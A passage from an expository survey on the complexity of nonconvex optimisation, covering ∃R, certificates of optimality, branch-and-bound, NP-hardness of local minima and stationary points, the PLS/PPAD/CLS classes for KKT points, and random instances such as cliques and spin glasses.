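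A coarser approximation is easy to compute but gives little information about the graph. A clique of 100 vertices gives a value of 0.99 and one of 1,000 vertices gives 0.999, so a value within one per cent of the best can come from a clique a tenth of the size. The clique size itself is extremely hard to approximate. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate it to within a factor of n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below one.

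### Solutions that are too long to write down

Global optimisation of general polynomials may be harder than every problem in NP. Deciding whether a polynomial f takes a value of t or lower means deciding whether real numbers exist that satisfy an inequality, so it belongs to the class *∃R* (read "exists R"). This class contains every problem that an algorithm can translate, in polynomial time, into the question whether real numbers exist that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) survey the class in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* and list complete problems, the hardest in the class, from geometry, game theory and machine learning.

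One of these complete problems is to decide whether several polynomials with integer coefficients are all zero at the same point. Replacing products with extra variables can reduce every polynomial in the system to degree two at most. The sum of their squares is then a single polynomial of degree four, which reaches zero exactly when the system has a solution. Deciding whether a degree-four polynomial ever reaches zero is therefore as hard as any problem in ∃R.

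∃R contains NP, and every problem in ∃R can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. Schaefer and colleagues report that nobody has ruled out ∃R being equal to NP, but most researchers think it unlikely. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP must have a short certificate, but for polynomial equations the natural certificate is a solution, which can be very long. The equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on up to x₃₁ fit in a few lines, but x₃₁ has about a billion binary digits. Other systems have irrational solutions, whose digits never end.

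Problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints avoid this complication. If such a problem has an optimum, it has one whose coordinates are fractions of moderate length.

### Proving that no better point exists

Proving that a point x is a global optimum requires an argument about all feasible points, whereas one better feasible point is enough to disprove it. In convex problems without constraints, a zero gradient at x proves global optimality and is easy to check. For nonconvex problems, no short proof of global optimality is known in general.

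To prove that a graph has a clique of 50 vertices, it is enough to list them. Proving that 50 is the maximum also requires showing that there is no clique of 51. Checking every set of 51 vertices would show this, but the proof would usually be far too long. If every graph without a clique of a given size had a short proof that it has none, then every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof, as every "yes" answer does. Most complexity theorists doubt this.

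Particular problems can still have short certificates. Let a ≈ −1.035 be the better minimum of the quartic f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x. Then

f(x) = f(a) + (x − a)²((x + a)² + 2a² − 2).

Since 2a² − 2 is about 0.14, both factors of the product are nonnegative for every x, so f never falls below f(a). Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets.

The same idea works for some problems with many variables. In the *MAX-CUT* problem, the goal is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let xᵢ be 1 for vertices in one group and −1 for vertices in the other. An edge between i and j then contributes (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to the total, which is 1 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. For a triangle, the total is (3 − s)/2, where s = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. The square (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² equals 3 + 2s and cannot be negative, so s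 is at least −3/2 and the total is at most 2.25. Since the total is a whole number, at most two edges can run between the groups. Separating one vertex from the other two achieves this and is therefore optimal.

A *convex relaxation* finds such bounds automatically. It replaces the feasible set with a larger convex one, whose optimum is easier to compute and at least as good. In MAX-CUT, the products xᵢxⱼ form a matrix with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation allows every symmetric matrix with these two properties, which turns the problem into a semidefinite program. For the triangle, the program's optimal value is 2.25.

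Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed how to turn the relaxed solution back into a division of the vertices. Their algorithm draws one random number for each vertex, with correlations given by the optimal matrix, and groups the vertices by the signs of their numbers. On average, this cuts at least 0.878 times the maximum number of edges. According to Danilova and colleagues, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture holds. The conjecture, which says that certain systems of constraints are hard to solve even approximately, was open for more than twenty years. An AI system proved it in 2026, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) recounts, so the limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

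Larger relaxations give tighter bounds. The *Lasserre hierarchy* is a sequence of semidefinite programs for polynomial problems, and its bounds converge to the global optimum if the constraints meet a certain condition. The matrix at level k has one row for each product of at most k variables, where a variable may repeat. With 50 variables, the matrix has 51 rows at level one, 1,326 at level two and 23,426 at level three. Zhang (2020) proved in *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* that even checking the convergence condition is NP-hard.

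*Branch-and-bound* combines bounds of this kind with a search:

1. Split the feasible set into pieces and compute a lower bound on f over each piece.
2. Discard every piece whose lower bound is above the best value found so far, since it cannot contain a better point.
3. Split the remaining pieces and repeat, until no remaining bound is more than ε below the best value found.

The final list of pieces and bounds proves that the answer is within ε of the global minimum.

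On the quartic, suppose the algorithm has already found the value −1.305 near x = −1.035. It divides the interval from 0 to 1.5 into ten pieces of length 0.15. The slope there is at most 7.8 in size, so within a piece f can fall at most 7.8 × 0.075 = 0.585 below its value at the midpoint. None of the ten midpoint values is below −0.706, so f stays above −1.30 on the whole interval. Ten function values are enough to eliminate the worse valley, but only because the formula for f provides a bound on the slope. Branch-and-bound therefore cannot certify an optimum of a black-box function about which nothing else is known.

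The method also applies to problems with a single negative eigenvalue. Suppose the objective is a convex function minus t², with t between 0 and 1. We can cut this range into 50 equal pieces and, on each piece, replace −t² with the straight line between its endpoints. The line is never above −t² and at most 0.0001 below it, so solving 50 convex problems gives the global minimum to within 0.0001. The NP-hardness proved by Pardalos and Vavasis therefore concerns high accuracy. But with ten directions of negative curvature, cutting each range into 50 pieces produces 50¹⁰ convex problems, or about 10¹⁷.

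Discarding large pieces early can save most of this work, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially. Solvers that guarantee a global optimum can typically handle general nonlinear problems with a hundred to a few hundred variables. For linear programs, which are convex, solvers can handle millions of variables.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, but this doesn't determine how much longer an algorithm must take. To estimate that, researchers long relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, there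 is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If so, finding the largest clique among n vertices and maximising a quadratic function over the simplex would also take exponential time.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, both found by AI, that solve 3-SAT in time

2^O(n log log n/√log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's proof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), has been formalised in Lean, and so has a version of OpenAI's with a slightly weaker bound. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof a month later.

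*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. Take the conditions "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", which five of the eight possible assignments satisfy. Because the conditions share x₂, one cannot count the solutions of each separately and multiply. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace x₂ in the second condition with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. The count becomes the polynomial 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition involves only x₃, so the two conditions are independent and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, the algorithm recovers the original count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the algorithm chooses several values of T at which the formula almost splits into small parts, and reconstructs the polynomial from those values.

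The refutation overturns some lower bounds and leaves others without support. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the new algorithms also find the largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them, in subexponential time. A clique is an independent set in the graph that has edges exactly where the original has none, so finding the largest clique no longer requires 2^(cn) steps, and neither does the Motzkin–Straus problem. Algorithms for other problems have not improved. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many variables.

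The new algorithms do not make any of these problems easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the solvers already in use.

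Neither the hidden-dip bound nor the NP-hardness results in this section depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with an older, weaker assumption, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove that SH holds exactly when no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any constant δ > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

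Many bounds that follow from ETH also follow from SH in a slightly weaker form. Suppose an algorithm can translate every 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem whose size is at most about s^b. Then SH rules out solving that problem in time 2^(L^(1/b−δ)), where L is the size of the instance. For independent sets b is 1, so under SH no algorithm finds the largest independent set in a graph of n vertices in time 2^(n^0.99). The same bound holds for maximising a quadratic function of n variables over the simplex, by way of cliques and the Motzkin–Straus theorem.

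## Why even an exact local optimum can be hard to find

Finding even a local minimum is NP-hard for polynomials of low degree. For this reason, Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, reject as a misconception the common explanation that nonconvex problems are hard because algorithms get stuck in local optima that aren't global. That explanation assumes an algorithm can reach a local optimum in the first place. Gradient descent can reach points with a small gradient with little computation, but that is a weaker goal, and for some simple polynomials even that is infeasible.

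### Recognising a local minimum

Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that even a simple test for a local minimum can be NP-hard. The test is to decide whether the origin is a local minimum of xᵀDx over all x ≥ 0, where D is a symmetric matrix and x ≥ 0 means that no coordinate of x is negative.

The gradient of xᵀDx is 2Dx, which is zero at the origin, so the origin is always a KKT point. Replacing x with tx multiplies the objective by t², so if the objective is negative at some feasible point, it is also negative at feasible points arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when xᵀDx ≥ 0 for every x ≥ 0, in which case D is called *copositive*.

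The matrix D = [[1, −2], [−2, 1]] gives the objective x₁² − 4x₁x₂ + x₂². It rises from the origin along both axes, but where x₁ = x₂ = t it equals −2t². The origin is therefore not a local minimum, because the objective is 0 there and negative at points arbitrarily close to it.

A point can be a local minimum despite having a direction of negative curvature, if the constraints exclude that direction. For example, the matrix [[1, 2], [2, 1]] has negative curvature along (1, −1), but the constraint x ≥ 0 rules out moving that way from the origin. Every term of the objective x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂² is nonnegative when x ≥ 0, so the origin is a local minimum. With n variables, a feasible descent direction might involve any of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets of the variables, which is about 10¹⁵ subsets for n = 50.

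These subsets can encode a hard problem about graphs. In a second paper, Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) use the question whether a graph has an independent set of r vertices. Let A be the adjacency matrix, I the identity matrix and J the matrix of all ones, and set

M = k(A + I) − J, with k = r − 1/2.

Suppose the coordinates of x add up to 1, so that xᵀJx = 1. Let α be the size of the graph's largest independent set. The Motzkin–Straus theorem, applied to the graph with edges and non-edges swapped, gives 1/α as the minimum of xᵀ(A + I)x. The minimum of xᵀMx is therefore k/α − 1, which is negative exactly when α exceeds k, that is, when the graph has an independent set of r vertices.

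The matrix D above equals 2M for two vertices with no edge between them and r = 2. The direction (1, 1) corresponds to the independent set that contains both vertices. Adding the edge changes 2M to [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so the objective becomes (x₁ + x₂)² and the origin is a local minimum.

Substituting xᵢ = yᵢ² removes the constraints. The first example becomes y₁⁴ − 4y₁²y₂² + y₂⁴, whose gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin, so the second-derivative test is inconclusive. This is why recognising a local minimum is NP-hard for polynomials of degree four, even without constraints.

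### Finding a local minimum

Even when it is hard to test whether a given point is a local minimum, finding one may not be hard, because the algorithm can choose which one to return and some may be easy to recognise. Ahmadi and Zhang give the example of minimising 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² over x ≥ 0. The origin is not a local minimum, because the value at (0, 1) is −2. But (1, 0) is one, since the objective equals 2x₂(x₁ − x₂), which is nonnegative whenever x₂ is small and x₁ is close to 1.

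In 1992 Panos Pardalos and Stephen Vavasis asked how hard it is to find a local minimum of a quadratic function over a *polytope*, a bounded region defined by linear constraints. Such a minimum always exists. Ahmadi and Zhang proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless P = NP. They minimise xᵀMx over x ≥ 0 with the additional constraint x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B, and show that the location of any local minimum reveals whether the graph has an independent set of r vertices:

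1. If there is no such set, xᵀMx is positive at every feasible point except the origin. Shrinking x towards the origin always lowers the objective, so the origin is the only local minimum.
2. If there is such a set, every local minimum lies on the outer boundary, where the coordinates add up to B.

To prove the second claim, suppose a local minimum x lies inside the outer boundary. x is not the origin, because M is not copositive. The positive weights in x can move up or down, so the gradient in those weights is zero and no curvature in them is negative. Because no curvature is negative, the largest independent set among the vertices with positive weight has at most k members. The zero gradient makes xᵀMx equal to zero, which implies that this set has at least k members. The set must then have exactly k = r − 1/2 members, which is impossible because k is not a whole number.

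Take two vertices and B = 10. If there is no edge, the only local minimum is (5, 5), where the objective given by 2M equals −50. If there is an edge, the only local minimum is the origin.

An approximate location is enough to tell the two cases apart, and B can be enormous because the input size depends on its number of digits. Ahmadi and Zhang therefore prove the same hardness result for algorithms that only need to get within distance cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c. With c = 10 and n = 100, the allowed error is 10¹⁰⁰.

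A local minimum can still be easier to find than a global one. Moré and Vavasis showed that in the concave knapsack problem a local minimum can be found in polynomial time, although finding a global one is NP-hard. For general polynomials, according to Zhang, finding a local minimum becomes hard at degree two under linear constraints and at degree four without constraints. In his lecture slides *Goals for NLP algorithms*, Murty concludes that the best one can hope for in a general nonconvex problem is a descending sequence that converges to a stationary point.

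### Stationary points of cubic polynomials

Even stationary points can be hard to find. Deciding whether a cubic polynomial has one is NP-hard, and the construction behind this result is short. Take quadratic functions q₁, …, qₘ of x and define

p(x, y) = y₁q₁(x) + … + yₘqₘ(x).

The derivative of p with respect to yᵢ is qᵢ(x), so at a stationary point all the qᵢ are zero. Conversely, if x solves the equations qᵢ(x) = 0 for all i, then (x, 0) is stationary. Systems of quadratic equations can express hard problems such as MAX-CUT, where the equations xᵢ² = 1 force each variable to be 1 or −1.

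One might expect the difficulty to disappear once an approximate solution is enough. Ahmadi and Hall show that it does not. Their first example uses the equations

x₁ = 1 and xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² + 1,

which give a cubic polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. The solution starts 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330, and the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. With 80 variables, half of them x's and half y's, the last x has more than 300 billion binary digits. An algorithm cannot even write down the exact stationary point in polynomial time.

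An approximate stationary point is no shorter to write down, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Ahmadi and Hall prove that every point with a gradient of length at most √n/4, written with ordinary fractions, takes a number of bits exponential in n. This tolerance allows each equation to be slightly wrong, but xᵢ² + 1 always exceeds xᵢ by at least 3/4, so m steps add at least about 3m/4, and the permitted errors can cancel only about 0.35m of this. The values therefore still grow in proportion to m, and squaring then dominates their growth. The tolerance is also large, since even the gradient at the origin, of length √(n/2), is less than three times as long.

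Their second result concerns cubics with an exact stationary point that is easy to write down, because every coordinate is −1, 0 or 1. Let C be the size of the largest coefficient. The gradient at the origin has length at most C√n. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a point where the gradient has length at most Cn^(1/2−η), for any fixed η > 0. With η = 1/4, C = 1 and n = 10,000, this second bound is 10, while the bound at the origin is 100.

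The proof encodes a clique problem as quadratic equations qᵢ(x) = 0, which have a solution if the graph has a clique of the required size. Otherwise, the squares of the qᵢ add up to at least 1 at every x. The construction uses K separate copies of the y variables, all multiplied by the same qᵢ, so if there is no clique, the gradient has length at least √K everywhere. An algorithm that finds a point with a shorter gradient has therefore shown that the clique exists.

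### What gradient descent assumes

None of this contradicts the bound of 2LΔ/ε² steps for gradient descent, which assumes the function is bounded below and L-smooth. The step count is also only practical if LΔ/ε² is moderate.

The cubics violate both assumptions, because they fall without limit in some directions and their curvature grows without limit. For y(x² + 1), the derivative with respect to y is at least 1 everywhere, so gradient descent lowers y forever and never reaches a point where the gradient is small.

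A lower bound alone does not restore the guarantee. Ahmadi and Hall construct degree-six polynomials that are bounded below and therefore have points with arbitrarily small gradients. Finding a point within distance 2ⁿ of the origin whose gradient has length at most Cn^(1/2−η) is still NP-hard, even when there is an exact stationary point with every coordinate equal to −1, 0 or 1. The curvature of these polynomials can be exponentially large in a region of this size, so no moderate L bounds it.

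If the search is confined to the box [0,1]ⁿ, there may be no point with a small gradient, because the minimum can lie on the boundary. Ahmadi and Hall cite a proof by Constantinos Daskalakis and co-authors that finding such a point is as hard as any search problem in NP, even if the function is smooth and the gradient tolerance ε is a constant. A KKT point, by contrast, always exists in this setting.

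Exact stationary points can be hard to find even when every stationary point is a global minimum. Ahmadi and Hall's example is

f(x, w) = e^w(q₁(x)² + … + qₘ(x)²).

The derivative with respect to w is f itself, so at a stationary point f is zero and x solves all the equations. But for any fixed x, moving w towards −∞ makes the gradient as small as desired, even if x doesn't solve the equations. Approximate stationary points are therefore easy to find, but finding one doesn't help solve the equations.

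Ahmadi and Zhang's quadratic problems involve no such violation. Their result holds even if B = 2n and every number in the problem is an integer between −2n and 2n. The region is bounded, the objective is smooth and bounded below, and the returned point may be off by a distance of up to √n/2. The difficulty comes from the goal of finding a local minimum. The origin is a KKT point in every instance, so an algorithm that only had to return a KKT point could return the origin.

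Ahmadi and Zhang's proof therefore left open how hard KKT points are to find on bounded regions. They are easy to find to moderate precision, but finding them to exponentially fine precision involves a different kind of hardness from NP-hardness.

### Search problems that always have a solution

On a bounded region defined by linear constraints, a KKT point always exists, because the global minimum is one. A proposed point is also easy to check by solving a linear program. Problems with both properties are called *total search problems* and form the class *TFNP*. A local minimum over a polytope also always exists, but it can be hard to recognise, so the problem of finding one lacks the second property.

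A total search problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, where *co-NP* is the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. Suppose an algorithm could translate every 3-SAT formula into a KKT problem and read off from any KKT point whether the formula is satisfiable. Even an unsatisfiable formula would produce a KKT problem with a solution, because the search problem is total. Anyone could check that solution in polynomial time and read off the answer "no", so it would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have such a proof, and NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

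Researchers therefore show that a total search problem is hard by comparing it with other problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist, such as *Iter* and *End-of-Line*.

In Iter, the nodes are numbered from 1 to 2ⁿ. A circuit maps each node either to itself or to a higher-numbered one, and it moves node 1. The task is to find a node that moves to one that stays put. With eight nodes, of which node 2 maps to itself, the arrows might be

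1 → 3 → 5 → 6 and 4 → 7 → 8.

The solutions are 5 and 7. Following the arrows from node 1 always leads to a solution, because the numbers cannot increase forever. But the circuit can be short even when the path is exponentially long. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ nodes.

*PLS*, short for polynomial local search, is the class of total search problems that an algorithm can translate into Iter in polynomial time. In these problems, a solution exists because a sequence of improving steps must end. A problem is *complete* for PLS if it belongs to PLS and every other problem in PLS translates into it.

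In End-of-Line, each of 2ⁿ vertices has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow. Two circuits compute the next and the previous vertex. Vertex 1 has an outgoing arrow but no incoming one, and the task is to find any other vertex where a line starts or ends. With eight vertices, the arrows might be

1 → 4 → 2 → 6, 7 → 3, and a loop between 5 and 8.

The solutions are 6, 7 and 3. The line from vertex 1 must end somewhere, since returning to an earlier vertex would give that vertex one incoming arrow too many. Unlike in Iter, the numbers can go down as well as up, so they do not measure progress. *PPAD* is the class of total search problems that translate into End-of-Line. Its best-known complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

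Finding a KKT point is in both PLS and PPAD, as *projected gradient descent* shows. This method takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest feasible point. With a suitable step size, each projected step lowers the objective until the process stops, so the problem is in PLS. The projected step is also a continuous map from the feasible set to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every such map on a bounded, closed convex set has a fixed point, which is a point it does not move. The fixed points of the projected step are exactly the KKT points, so the problem is in PPAD.

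In 2011 Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class *CLS*, for continuous local search, to describe problems of this kind. Any CLS problem can be translated into one about two Lipschitz functions on a cube, a potential p and a map g from the cube to itself. The task is to find a point x where applying g lowers p by at most ε. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that CLS was smaller than the intersection PPAD ∩ PLS.

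### KKT points on a square

Fearnley and colleagues disproved the conjecture. They showed that finding an approximate KKT point on the unit square [0,1]² is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS when circuits describe the objective and its gradient and the precision may be exponentially fine. This problem also belongs to CLS, so CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

The proof starts with an End-of-Line instance and an Iter instance, where the task is to solve either one. It constructs an objective f on the square such that every approximate KKT point gives a solution to at least one of the two instances.

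First they divide the square into 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ cells and let the cells on the diagonal represent the vertices of the End-of-Line problem. Each arrow becomes a path between two of these cells. f falls along the path if the arrow leads to a higher-numbered vertex and rises if it leads to a lower-numbered one. Away from the paths, f slopes down towards the corner where the path from vertex 1 begins. The ends of lines then produce KKT points, as intended.

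But KKT points also appear where f switches between falling and rising. Along the line 1 → 4 → 2 → 6, f falls from vertex 1 to vertex 4, rises from vertex 4 to vertex 2, and then starts to fall again. This creates KKT points at vertices 4 and 2, neither of which is a solution.

Fearnley and colleagues cannot remove these false solutions, so they make them hard to find. At each turning point they insert a small region, the PLS-Labyrinth, with paths that encode the Iter problem. Its only KKT points lie at solutions of Iter. Every KKT point on the square therefore solves one of the two original problems.

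The precision has to be exponentially fine because the square is divided into so many cells. With n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ cells along each side.

This completeness result is strong evidence of hardness but not a proof, even if P ≠ NP. Given any problem from PPAD and any problem from PLS, a polynomial-time algorithm for KKT points at this precision would solve at least one of the two. Decades of research have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for either class. Cryptography provides further evidence, because several standard assumptions, including the hardness of the learning with errors problem, imply that some problems in CLS are hard.

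### Removing the constraints

Without constraints, the corresponding problem is to find a point where the gradient of a smooth, bounded function has length at most ε. Hollender and Zampetakis proved that this problem is PLS-complete in every dimension from two up when ε can be exponentially small. It is in PLS because each gradient step lowers the function by a guaranteed amount.

Hollender and Zampetakis show that finding a point with a small gradient is as hard as any problem in PLS. They cover the plane with identical copies of a patterned square. A smooth function that repeats in this way must have a minimum and a maximum in every copy, and both have zero gradient. They place each of these points in a region that encodes an Iter problem, and arrange the slopes elsewhere so that no point outside these regions has a small gradient.

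Finding a stationary point on the whole plane is therefore at least as hard as finding a KKT point on a square, and probably harder, since PLS contains CLS and most researchers think PLS is larger. The constraints help here, which is surprising because constraints usually make optimisation harder. A bounded region guarantees that the gradient step has a fixed point, and points on the boundary can count as solutions even if the gradient there is large.

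In the oracle model, an algorithm provably needs only on the order of 1/√ε queries on a square, compared with 1/ε on the whole plane. For ε = 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 queries instead of ten billion.

### Quadratic and bilinear objectives

Hardness also arises for ordinary formulas, not only for the purpose-built circuits that define the hard functions on the square. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* that finding a KKT point of a quadratic polynomial over the cube [0,1]ⁿ is CLS-complete. Degree two is the lowest possible degree for such a result, because with a linear objective the problem is linear programming. The number of variables in this result grows with the problem instead of staying fixed at two.

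Their proof uses a quadratic polynomial to imitate a circuit. As a small example, suppose a circuit computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and then outputs x₄ = −2x₃. Now consider

(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)² + δ(x₄ + 2x₃)² + δ²x₄,

where δ is small and x₃ and x₄ are free to take any value. The squares keep both calculations nearly correct, and the last term rewards a low output. Setting the derivatives for x₃ and x₄ to zero gives x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + δ². The derivative with respect to x₁ is then −2δ², which is δ² times the derivative of the circuit's output. The small error in x₃ thus carries the output's gradient back to the inputs, much as backpropagation does in a neural network. To imitate circuits that are not linear, Fearnley and colleagues also use the limits 0 and 1 on each variable.

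Deeper circuits need smaller weights. With δ = 0.01 and 20 successive calculations, the last weight is about 10⁻⁴⁰. The construction therefore relies on coefficients of very different sizes, and for some time researchers did not know whether the problem was still hard without them.

A related question concerned *bilinear* polynomials, which may contain products such as x₁x₂ but no squares. A bilinear objective is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so any variable can be moved to 0 or 1 without raising the objective. Some corner of the cube is therefore always a global minimum, and hence a KKT point. A quadratic objective with squared terms may have no KKT point at a corner. For example, the only KKT point of x² − x on [0,1] is x = 1/2.

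Despite this simpler structure, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding a KKT point of a bilinear polynomial over the cube is also CLS-complete. They start from a quadratic problem and replace each square x² with a product xy of two copies of the variable. The difficulty is that the copies may disagree. Additional control variables deal with this:

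- If a control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1 at a KKT point, the copies agree, and their common value solves the quadratic problem.
- If every control variable is 0 or 1, together they encode a point on a very fine grid that no single grid step can improve, and from which an algorithm can calculate a solution.

This reduction also needs very large coefficients. *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis, 2026) then showed that the two kinds of objective differ when the coefficients are small whole numbers.

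For bilinear objectives, the problem can then be solved in polynomial time. A local search starts at any corner and switches a variable between 0 and 1 whenever this lowers the objective. Each switch lowers it by at least 1. With 100 variables and coefficients of size at most 10, there are at most 5,050 terms, so the objective can vary by at most 50,500 between corners. The search therefore ends after at most 50,500 switches, at a corner that is a KKT point. With coefficients near 2¹⁰⁰, this argument gives no useful bound.

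The problem remains CLS-complete for quadratic objectives. Deligkas and colleagues replace each term with a tiny coefficient, such as 2⁻⁴⁰xy, by a chain of 42 auxiliary variables. At a KKT point, the values of x and y travel along the chain in opposite directions and halve at every step. No coefficient in the chain's formula exceeds 15 in absolute value, but minimising the formula over the auxiliary variables gives exactly 2⁻⁴⁰xy. The extreme precision is now in the values of the variables instead of the coefficients. Approximate KKT points of moderate precision are still easy to find.

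| Problem | Domain | Precision | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimum of a quadratic | polytope | location within distance cⁿ | NP-hard |
| Stationary point of a cubic | whole space | gradient at most Cn^(1/2−η) | NP-hard |
| Stationary point of a smooth, bounded function | whole space, dimension two or more | exponentially fine | PLS-complete |
| Stationary point of a smooth, bounded function | whole space | moderate | polynomial time |
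| KKT point of a smooth function | square | exponentially fine | CLS-complete |
| KKT point of a smooth function | cube [0,1]ⁿ | moderate | polynomial time |
| KKT point of a quadratic, with large or small coefficients | cube [0,1]ⁿ | exact | CLS-complete |
| KKT point of a bilinear polynomial, large coefficients | cube [0,1]ⁿ | exact | CLS-complete |
| KKT point of a bilinear polynomial, small coefficients | cube [0,1]ⁿ | exact | polynomial time |

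In the construction by Deligkas and colleagues, the coefficients are small but still grow with the size of the problem, because a variable that appears in many terms gains a squared term from every chain. It is an open question whether exact KKT points of quadratics remain hard to find when all coefficients stay below a fixed constant. Global minimisation is still NP-hard under that restriction, since MAX-CUT can be written with such coefficients.

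## The gap on random problems

The hardness proofs so far use instances constructed to be hard, such as quadratic functions that encode graphs. Instances that arise in practice might be far easier. One way to investigate this is to study what an algorithm achieves on almost every randomly drawn instance as the instance size grows. For several such problems, a gap remains between the optimal value and the best value any known polynomial-time algorithm reaches.

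### Cliques in a random graph

In a random graph on n vertices, a fair coin toss decides whether an edge joins each pair. A set of k vertices is a clique if all k(k − 1)/2 of its pairs are joined, so the expected number of cliques of size k is the number of such sets times 2^(−k(k−1)/2). With n = 2²⁰, about a million vertices, this is about 600 for k = 33 but only 0.002 for k = 34. The largest clique therefore almost certainly has 33 vertices. To leading order, its size is 2 log₂ n, which gives 40 here. The difference comes from lower-order corrections, which are still large at a million vertices.

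Greedy search builds a maximal clique one vertex at a time. Each pick roughly halves the number of vertices that can still join, so in a graph with n vertices the candidates run out after about log₂ n picks, or about 20 picks for a million vertices. The resulting clique is a local optimum, but it is only about half the size of the largest clique.

In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique of size (1 + η) log₂ n, for some constant η > 0, in a random graph with n vertices. Le, Pavan and colleagues (2026) report in *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* that the question is still open, but they give an algorithm faster than exhaustive search, which takes about n^(½ log₂ n) steps. Their algorithm draws greedy cliques, which have size about log₂ n, almost uniformly at random until one extends to the larger size. The graph has about n^((c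 − c²/2) log₂ n) cliques of size c log₂ n, and comparing this count for c = 1 and c = 1 + η shows that roughly one in n^((η²/2) log₂ n) of the smaller cliques extends. For η = 0.1, the exponent in the running time is a hundredth of that for exhaustive search, but it still grows with log₂ n, so the running time is not polynomial.

Nobody has shown that this random problem is hard, even assuming P ≠ NP, as Gamarnik (2025) points out in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*. Worst-case assumptions rarely imply anything about random data. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) found an exception in learning theory, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. In their problem, the examples reveal scattered bits of a solution to a hidden logical formula with n variables. With about n examples, the learner can read off the solution, but with only a few, it gets just the formula and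 must solve it. If NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, no fast learner can succeed with only about log n examples. The examples are random, but the formula can be contrived, so the proof does not carry over to random cliques.

### Spin glasses

The theory is most precise for *spin glasses*, which physicists introduced as models of disordered magnets. Mathematically, a spin glass is a polynomial with random coefficients:

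H(σ) = N^(−(p−1)/2) Σ G_{i₁…iₚ} σ_{i₁}⋯σ_{iₚ}.

The sum runs over all choices of p indices from 1 to N, and the coefficients G are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The goal is to maximise H either over the corners of a cube, where every σᵢ is 1 or −1, or over the sphere on which the squares of the σᵢ add up to N. The case p = 2 on the cube is the *Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model*. Mixed models combine terms of several degrees.

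The terms of H conflict with one another. In σ₁σ₂ + σ₂σ₃ − σ₁σ₃, for example, the first two terms are both positive only if all three signs agree, which makes the third term negative. With N variables there are a great many such conflicts.

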